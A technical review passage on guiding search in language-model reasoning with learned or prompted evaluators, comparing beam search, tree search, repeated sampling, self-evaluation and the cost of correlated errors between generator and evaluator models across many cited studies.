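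### Search and repeated sampling with trained evaluators

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling as both grow. They trained Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B further on GSM8K or MATH to serve as generators. They also trained two kinds of evaluator from these generators: a process reward model to judge validity and a value model to estimate promise.

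Yu and colleagues compared the coverage of beam search and repeated sampling at the same number of finished solutions. The beam search generated eight candidates for each path it kept. On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led by over 20 points with one solution. With 16 solutions, repeated sampling was ahead, and with 32 it led by about 5 points. On MATH, search guided by the process reward model trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 solutions. Search guided by the value model trailed by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH.

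The losses were generally larger on harder problems. The table shows the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on the five difficulty levels of MATH.

| Evaluator and finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
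| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

When Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of the training data, the value model's deficit on those problems grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The process reward model may have done worse overall because its training labels, from the public Math-Shepherd dataset, were noisy and incomplete.

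Counting only finished solutions leaves out much of the computation that search uses. A search that returns one solution generates eight candidates at every step, so part of its early lead comes from generating about eight times as much text. At 32 solutions, search still generated far more text than repeated sampling but found correct answers to fewer problems.

Coverage, however, overstates the benefit of repeated sampling, because something still has to pick the right answer out of the 32. A proof checker or a good set of software tests can do this, but an imperfect evaluator may lose much of that benefit.

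To find out where searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution 16 times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures with the value model, the generator produced valid candidates at every step, but the program discarded all of them at some point. The test is approximate, because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer and 16 attempts can miss a difficult solution.

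Increasing the number of candidates while keeping the beam at eight brought no improvement on MATH and sometimes lowered coverage. In a test of the first step alone, raising the number of candidates to as many as 256 made valid steps available for more problems, but the evaluator's success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. One would expect this pattern if the evaluator scored some bad steps too highly.

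Cinquin and colleagues' finding that tree search did no better than re-ranking in their tests also fits this explanation. When they raised the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 and kept only the best, average accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%, while the number of tokens generated more than tripled. They also designed a search that kept sampling steps until a higher score seemed unlikely to justify more sampling. It reached 70.5% or 71.4%, depending on how heavily they penalized sampling.

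The rule for ranking finished answers also mattered. Choosing the answer with the highest score on its last step gave 72.7%, while choosing the one with the highest score on any step gave 68.8%. Under the second rule, an inflated score on any one step can make an answer win.

The evaluator's scores were less reliable early in a solution, when a beam search makes its first irreversible choices. They were also less reliable on problem sets other than GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the evaluator's training problems.

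### What carries over to prompted evaluators

Neither study tested an instruction-tuned model given only a prompt as the evaluator. Both mechanisms still apply to such a model, because beam search deletes low-scoring steps and favours inflated scores regardless of how the scores are produced. The sizes of the losses and the point at which repeated sampling overtakes beam search don't carry over, because they depend on the evaluator's particular errors. Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger evaluators or more training data would reduce those errors.

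Process reward models and prompted general models may also differ in how much worse they do on unfamiliar problems. A process reward model trained on two sets of mathematics problems has a narrow range, while a general model was trained on many kinds of text. But a prompted model can still lack training in checking a particular kind of work, as the Sudoku results showed.

In a recent experiment with prompted evaluators, results improved as the search grew. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B to guide beam searches on open-ended questions in medicine and science. The evaluators scored each partial answer from 0 to 100 for its potential to become a good complete answer. A larger model then graded the final answers against a list of criteria.

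| Generator, questions and evaluator | No search | 4 candidates, keep 1 | 8 candidates, keep 2 | 20 candidates, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine, Qwen3 | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine, GPT-OSS | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science, Qwen3 | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science, GPT-OSS | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |

Scores rose with the size of the search in all eight combinations tested, but Llama-3.1-8B never did better on science questions with search than without it. Re-ranking complete answers with the same evaluators was more dependable. It beat a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 with forty.

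The evaluators had an unusual advantage because they could read the grading criteria while scoring. The program also kept more branches whenever it generated more candidates, so the experiment didn't test the effect of extra candidates at a fixed beam width. It does show that a larger search with a prompted evaluator doesn't have to give worse results, at least up to 20 candidates per step.

### When a false rejection costs little

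False rejection is less harmful if the program can ask for another step. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure in which the evaluator answers only yes or no. The program asks the generator for a next step until the evaluator accepts one, then moves on. If too many attempts fail, the program returns "I don't know".

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the generator gets each one right 20% of the time. Without an evaluator, it completes a correct solution about once in ten million attempts. With a perfect evaluator and up to 31 tries per step, it succeeds 99% of the time.

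If the evaluator randomly rejects half of the right steps, the program needs about twice as many tries but can still succeed 99% of the time. If the evaluator instead accepts every right step and 5% of wrong ones, a sixth of the accepted steps are wrong, so all ten accepted steps are right only 16% of the time.

Balcan and colleagues therefore give separate guarantees for the two errors. They assume that, on a share γ of problems, the generator has at least some fixed chance of producing a correct next step after any correct beginning. With probability at least 1 − δ over the evaluator's training, the procedure satisfies

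$$P(\text{wrong solution}) \le \varepsilon_s$$

$$P(\text{“I don't know”}) \le (1-\gamma) + \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s + \delta$$

The term εₛ depends on how many false acceptances the evaluator can make while it learns, and ε꜀ depends on how many false rejections it can make in that time. False rejections therefore raise the limit on unanswered problems but not the limit on wrong solutions, and an evaluator that never accepts a wrong step never produces a wrong solution.

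Avoiding all false acceptances can lead to many more mistakes overall, though. Suppose the learner knows that one of 1,024 possible evaluators is perfect. It can find a good one with at most 10 mistakes if both kinds are allowed. If it must never accept a wrong step, it may make up to 1,023 false rejections. In the example that Balcan and colleagues use to prove this, allowing a single false acceptance reduces the total to one mistake.

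A false rejection can also lead to a false acceptance later. After a correct step is rejected, the generator may switch to a different kind of step, including wrong ones that weren't in the evaluator's training data. Balcan and colleagues prove that training an evaluator only on records of a perfect evaluator's decisions can leave it prone to this error, because a perfect evaluator never rejects a correct step and so its records don't include the switch. Training on the evaluator's own interactions, with an expert correcting its mistakes, gives a better guarantee.

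These results don't guarantee anything about a prompted model, because nobody has established comparable limits on its errors. They also require a correct step to be both valid and promising, so they don't cover an evaluator that checks only the arithmetic in the Game of 24.

The results support a strict threshold when the program can retry. But an ordinary beam search doesn't retry, so rejecting a correct step often means keeping a wrong one.

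### Changing the search rule

The way the program uses the scores can therefore be part of the problem. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* by changing the search rule while keeping the generator and evaluator the same. They started from a Monte Carlo tree search modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. The generator was Llama-2 7B, trained further on each task, and the evaluator was a trained value model built on it.

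When the original search failed, it had often spent most of its visits on a few steps, and larger budgets made this imbalance worse. The search chose the next step largely by visit counts, so it could pick a step that looked good early because it kept returning to that step.

Their replacement, ReSCALE, uses a method called sequential halving to choose each step. With eight candidates and 24 visits, it works in three rounds:

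1. It visits each of the eight candidates once and drops the worse half.
2. It visits each of the remaining four twice and drops two.
3. It visits each of the last two four times and keeps the better one.

Each visit adds evaluations from further down the branch, so one inflated score has less influence on the final choice. ReSCALE also adds random noise when it picks the initial candidates and changes the rule for choosing steps deeper in the tree.

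| Search budget | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: ReSCALE | Game of 24: original | Game of 24: ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the large budget was 16,000 to 18,000 tokens, more than twice the medium one. Moving from the medium budget to the large one lowered the original search's accuracy by 3.1 points and raised ReSCALE's by 0.5. That gain is smaller than the variation between settings, so the results support the claim that ReSCALE prevents the decline more strongly than the claim that more search keeps helping. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1%. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points without sequential halving and by 1.7 points without the noise.

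Re-ranking 32 answers with the same value model gave 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on the Game of 24, so tree search had an advantage, especially in the game. The model is old and the evaluator was trained for each task, so the advantage may not be the same size with current models. But the experiment shows that a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the scores can't improve the results further.

### Relying less on the scores

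The simplest remedy is to keep more branches. In the earlier example with 20 candidates, the top-scored candidate is correct 44% of the time, but the top three include a correct one 95% of the time. With 40 candidates, the top three include a correct one only 79% of the time, so the beam has to widen as the number of candidates grows. Yu and colleagues found that wider beams brought the value model's choices closer to perfect ones, though a large gap remained even when the beam kept 16 branches.

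A wide beam helps less if it fills up with versions of the same mistake. Joo and Klabjan therefore subtract a penalty for similarity from the total score of the set *Q* of partial solutions that the program keeps:

$$\sum_{i\in Q}s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in Q}K_{ij}}$$

Here *s* is a candidate's score, *K* measures similarity from 0 to 1, and *B* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose *B* is 0.5 and the program keeps two candidates. An identical pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.9 gets 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. An unrelated pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 gets 1.6 − 0.71 = 0.89, so the program keeps that pair.

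This raised beam search accuracy on MATH500 by 0.6 to 4.4 points with a small trained process reward model, depending on the generator and budget, and added less than 1% to the running time. Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17% to 35% across their tests, but these are relative gains. They include large percentage changes on sets of 30 hard problems, where the generators solved only a few.

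Another remedy is to delay pruning, since scores tend to be more reliable near the end of a solution. But with three candidates per step, a program that prunes nothing has 9 branches after two steps and 81 after four. A rollout completes a partial solution, so the evaluator can score a finished one without the program having to keep every branch. When Yu and colleagues had the value model score one completed version of each partial solution instead of the partial solution itself, the program kept a valid candidate 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points more often.

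Choosing partly at random worked better still on the harder problems. Yu and colleagues drew candidates with probabilities based on their scores, instead of always keeping the best. On MATH, the most random setting kept a valid candidate 6.1 percentage points more often, and 11.2 points more often on problems harder than any in training. Because the scores estimate probabilities between 0 and 1, the best candidate in that setting was at most about 11% more likely to be drawn than the worst. Nearly random choices did better than the value model's top eight, probably because they were more varied. These tests measured individual choices and did not run the search with random selection to the end.

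A program can also return to earlier choices. The backtracking method by Rohatgi and colleagues, which sometimes erases the newest step, did better than forward-only methods at generating balanced brackets and test cases for Python programs. They aimed to produce the right mix of outputs, so the results don't directly show how well the method would find a single correct answer.

Search can also be combined with repeated sampling. One method described in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) runs a beam search and then takes a majority vote among the finished solutions. This reduces the influence of the final scores, but it can't recover an answer the search has pruned from every branch.

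Drawing some answers independently of the search can solve some of the problems on which the search has lost every correct path. In the first example in this section, eight solutions from search cover 69% of problems, eight independent samples cover 57%, and four of each cover 74%. Running several separate searches would also help if the evaluator's errors were random, but if it rejects the same good step every time, each new search will fail at that step.

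## When the generator and the evaluator are the same model

Restarting a failed search helps only if the evaluator doesn't repeat its mistake. Repeated mistakes are a particular risk when one model both generates and evaluates steps, because the misconception that led it to write a wrong step can also lead it to approve that step. In the earlier problem, a coat costs £60 after a 25% discount. A model that adds a quarter of £60 and answers £75 may check the step by taking a quarter of £60 again and find the arithmetic correct.

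### The cost of shared errors

Suppose a generator gets 60 of 100 steps right, and an evaluator judges 80 of the 100 correctly. If the evaluator errs equally often on right and wrong steps, it rejects 12 right steps and accepts 8 wrong ones. In the table, the evaluator still makes 20 errors, but more of them fall on wrong steps, as would happen if it shared a misconception with the generator.

| Right steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Accepted steps that are right | Five right steps in a row |
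|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 86% | 46% |
| 6 | 14 | 79% | 32% |
| 0 | 20 | 75% | 24% |

The last column assumes that the program asks for new steps until the evaluator accepts one. Without an evaluator, the generator would get all five steps right 8% of the time. The evaluator improves on this in every row, but the overlap between its errors and the generator's halves the success rate, even though the evaluator's accuracy stays at 80%.

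In general, let *p* be the probability that a step is right, *e* the probability that the evaluator errs, and *b* the probability that the step is wrong and the evaluator accepts it. The share of accepted steps that are right is

$$\frac{p-e+b}{p-e+2b}$$

As long as *p* is larger than *e*, this share falls as *b* rises. If the two kinds of error were independent, *b* would be 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 in the example.

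### Early tests of self-correction

In 2023 several papers reported that language models reasoned better after criticising and revising their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on an answer key. The program had used the key to stop revising once an answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

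In a repeat of the procedure without the answer key, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again after reading its review, for up to two rounds.

| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no key | With the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
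| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 36.5% | not tested |

Even the gains with the answer key are weak evidence about the models' judgement. The commonsense questions have five options, so two random guesses among the options not yet tried would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers on GSM8K, it kept the first one about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. The loss varied a lot between models, though. Across three different review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo got one to three fewer questions right out of 200 on GSM8K than it had at first, while Llama-2's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points with each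 prompt.

Letting copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other did not solve the problem either. Two rounds of debate among three copies took nine responses per question and reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

These experiments combine judging with revising, but a tree search needs only the judging. Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's verdicts separately on the Game of 24, graph colouring and Blocksworld, in which a plan has to rearrange stacks of blocks. They also used "Mystery Blocksworld", which disguises the same kind of planning problem by renaming the actions and conditions.

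They then had GPT-4 propose a solution, criticise it and try again, for up to 15 rounds or until it accepted its own answer. For comparison, they repeated the original question up to 15 times, stopping early if an exact checking program confirmed that an answer was correct.

| Task | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Solved: one answer | Solved: GPT-4 checks | Solved: program checks |
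|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 5% | 3% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 16% | 2% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 40% | 55% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 4% | 0% | 9% |

Some of these verdicts were poorer than the overall accuracy suggests. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the graph colourings correctly, but only 118 of the 500 were valid, so rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%. It also rejected nearly every plan in Mystery Blocksworld, valid or not. Mystery Blocksworld differs from ordinary Blocksworld only in its names, so GPT-4's better judgement in the ordinary version seems to have depended on familiar wording.

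In the Game of 24, the error rates look low enough for self-checking to help. With the checking program, GPT-4 solved 28% of puzzles within 15 attempts and 42% within 25, which a 2.2% chance of success per attempt would explain. From that chance and the error rates in the table, Iyengar's formula predicts that GPT-4 would solve about 12% of puzzles by checking its own answers, but it solved 3%. GPT-4 may have accepted its own wrong expressions more often than it accepted wrong ones in the separate test, or its criticism may have made its next attempts worse.

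In most of the tasks, the checking program did not need to identify what was wrong. The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when the program identified the first error in each failed plan, and 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong.

### Preference for a model's own answers

A model may also favour its own answers because it wrote them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examines this on questions with known answers, where preferring the better answer doesn't count as bias. Models still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on questions where they had performed poorly as generators. Writing a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

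A model may prefer its own inferior answer because it favors its own output, or because it can't solve the question and is bad at judging any answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) separated these explanations by measuring how strongly a model preferred its own inferior answer to a better one, then repeating the measurement with another model's inferior answer to the same question in place of its own. Only the difference between the two measurements counts as self-preference.

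On 20 competition problems that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong, it gave its own answer an average probability of 54% of being the better one, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.1-70B gave its own wrong answers a slightly lower probability than other models' wrong answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported remained. Reasoning before the verdict had inconsistent effects, but it seemed to increase the bias in Qwen models.

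The other 90% still matters for tree search. A wrong step does the same damage whether the evaluator accepts it because the same model generated it or would accept the same mistake from any model. The control helps explain the error but doesn't make the evaluator more accurate.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares self-judgement with judgement of other models' answers, using 37 models and nine kinds of task. Models improved results least when judging their own answers, somewhat more when judging answers from models in the same family, and most when judging answers from other families. Stronger solvers accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Wrong answers were also more likely to pass when the judging model and the model being judged produced solutions with similar meanings.

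Part of this pattern may arise because, when a strong model judges other model families, many of the answers come from weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to catch.

The gain from self-judgement can also be small because the model has already checked its work and corrected the errors it can find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

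### Models that train on their own judgements

Self-judgement can still be useful if it is right more often than wrong. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* describes Gemma 3 models that train on their own verdicts, mainly using Knights and Knaves puzzles. In one procedure, a model criticises and revises its solution until it accepts the result. It is then trained to prefer the accepted version to the rejected one.

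In 100 puzzles, one round of revision by the 4-billion-parameter model fixed 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones, raising the number of right answers from 59 to 74. The 1-billion-parameter model fixed and spoiled similar numbers of answers, especially on harder puzzles.

The smallest model's verdicts barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. Given 50 of each, it accepted 16 right ones and 15 wrong ones. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 right and 21 wrong. After a simpler form of training on its own verdicts, without revision, it accepted 31 right and 9 wrong, so the training improved its judgement too.

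| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Trained on its own verdicts, with revision | Trained with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The largest model nearly matched the result of training with an answer key. But the version with the key only sorted sampled solutions into right and wrong and didn't revise them, so the comparison doesn't show that the model's verdicts were nearly as good as the key.

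Three rounds of the simpler training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on single answers from 31.0% to 44.1%, while coverage with 32 samples barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The training mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach. An evaluator has the same effect when it chooses among samples, and here the model's own verdicts were good enough to achieve it.

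### Tree search guided by self-evaluation

*SELT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from self-evaluation within a tree search. The program runs 100 steps of Monte Carlo tree search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both generator and evaluator, without training it for either role. It groups similar answers and shows the model the best one from each group when asking it to score a new answer.

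The program also changes how the search uses the scores. If *Q* is the sum of a step's scores, *N* is its number of visits and μ is the average score in the whole tree, the estimated value of the step is

$$\frac{2\mu + Q}{2 + N}$$

This keeps one lucky score from dominating the search. If the tree averages 0.5, a step with a single score of 0.9 gets a value of 0.63. After ten visits averaging 0.9, its value is 0.83.

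A second change concerns the bonus for rarely tried steps. Wu and colleagues leave out visits to the parent and use only the step's own visits, which makes the bonus proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N}}$$

The bonus is meant to keep the usual preference for less-visited steps, but it fails to do so at low counts. A step with one visit gets no bonus because ln 1 = 0, and a step with three visits gets the largest.

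The table shows accuracy on about 100 multiple-choice questions per subject. Every tree search except the plain one ends with the model choosing between two candidates, one from the best branch and one from the groups of similar answers.

| Method | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 49.0% | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Plain Monte Carlo tree search | 39.0% | 71.6% | 56.0% |
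| Tree search with final choice | 51.0% | 67.6% | 55.0% |
| With new value estimate | 51.0% | 77.5% | 58.0% |
| With new bonus | 49.0% | 67.6% | 45.0% |
| With both changes | 50.0% | 80.4% | 64.0% |

The full method answered one more question correctly than a single chain of thought in mathematics, nine more in physics and three more in chemistry. It did this without an outside evaluator, but the baseline is weak because a search with 100 steps uses far more computation than one chain. Wu and colleagues did not compare the method with a majority vote or re-ranking that used the same amount of computation.

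The ablations, which add or remove parts of the method, don't show how much the model's judgement contributed, because every version of the search uses the model's own scores and none replaces them with random ones. The two changes to the formula don't help consistently. When each step rewrote the whole answer instead of adding a sentence, mathematics accuracy was 63.0% with the new value estimate alone and 46.0% with both changes.

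The final choice shows the model's judgement more directly. In chemistry, at least one of the two finalists was right on 74% of questions, but the model's choice was right on 64%. The group representatives included the right answer on 90% of questions, which is less impressive than it looks because there could be five representatives and each question has only four options.

Results were also mixed on a test of calling software tools. The full method scored slightly higher than a single answer on tasks that needed one tool, but on tasks that needed several, it was slightly worse than a single chain of thought at filling in the tools' parameters.

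### Using a different model as the evaluator

A different evaluator model might not share the generator's misconceptions, but models from separate developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

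Pairs of more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after controlling for shared developers. A stronger evaluator may therefore make fewer errors overall while sharing more of the remaining ones with a strong generator.

Some of this agreement arises because almost all models tend to pick certain wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how likely models were to pick each wrong answer. They then tested whether models that write differently also make different mistakes, using 38 models and ten benchmarks.

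To compare two models' writing, they compressed answers to the same open-ended prompts separately and together. If *C* is the length of a compressed text, the distance between answers *x* and *y* is

$$\frac{C(xy)-\min(C(x),C(y))}{\max(C(x),C(y))}$$

The distance is small when the two answers share patterns, so that one helps to compress the other. Tieman and Markou also compared shuffled versions of the answers to remove the effect of using the same characters equally often.

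Shared errors averaged 0.167 for the model pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference by itself. After controlling for meaning and ability, the rank correlation between distance in writing and shared errors was only −0.22, so choosing a model that writes differently should help somewhat but can't guarantee independent verdicts.

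Adding models has the same limitation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Weak voters can also make a majority vote less accurate than the best model, so the vote alone doesn't show how much of the loss came from shared errors.

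A simple formula shows how quickly the benefit runs out. If *n* evaluators have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, averaging three models leaves 85% of a single model's error variance, compared with 33% if their errors were independent. Adding more such models could not bring it below 77%. Forecasts are an extreme case, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Errors in judging reasoning steps may be less correlated.

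### What the other remedies add

Asking the same model for repeated verdicts reduces only the errors that vary from one verdict to the next. Suppose the model accepts 20% of wrong steps. If its verdicts are independent, a majority vote of three lowers that to 10.4%. But if a systematic error makes it accept the same 20% every time, the majority vote still accepts 20%.

The Gemma tests in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* suggest that repeatable errors were a larger problem than random ones. Across two models, two tasks and four prompts, taking a majority of three verdicts changed accuracy by no more than about one question in 60. Changing the prompt made much more difference. On Knights and Knaves, the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 90.0%, depending on the prompt. A new prompt can add instructions about what to check.

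The model can also solve the problem again without seeing the candidate solution, and accept the candidate only if the answers match. This prevents a persuasive but wrong solution from influencing the check, though the model could still repeat the same mistake.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 50% of the time and one common mistake 30% of the time, while its other answers never match. Among matching answers, 74% are then right, up from 50% of all answers. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and the common mistake 50%, only 26% of matching answers are right, down from 30%. Like a majority vote, the method favours whichever answer the model gives most often.

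Kim and colleagues found a related weakness when they marked models' answers by comparing them with another model's. This method overrated models weaker than the reference model, especially those from the same developer, because matching mistakes counted as correct. It underrated stronger models because their correct answers were marked wrong where the reference model was mistaken.

| Remedy | What it adds | Effect on shared errors |
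|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdicts | another draw from the same model | none; reduces random noise |
| Solving afresh | an attempt made without the candidate | helps if the mistake is uncommon |
| A different model | different training | partial, since many errors overlap |
| Running the code | the program's actual behaviour | catches failures that both roles missed |
| A proof checker | a test of each step against formal rules | catches every invalid step |

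Running code and checking proofs can help more because the results don't depend on what the model has learned. In the database experiments described earlier, rejecting queries that would not run removed many errors that the evaluator had missed. But code can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. Tests written by the same model may also repeat its misunderstanding of the task.

Using a proof checker leaves a similar gap between the problem and its formal version. If the model mistranslates the problem into formal language, the checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. But when the translation is correct, an invalid proof can't pass just because it looks convincing.

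Both checks are hardest to use on unfinished solutions, since most unfinished code can't run and a proof checker tests validity but not promise.
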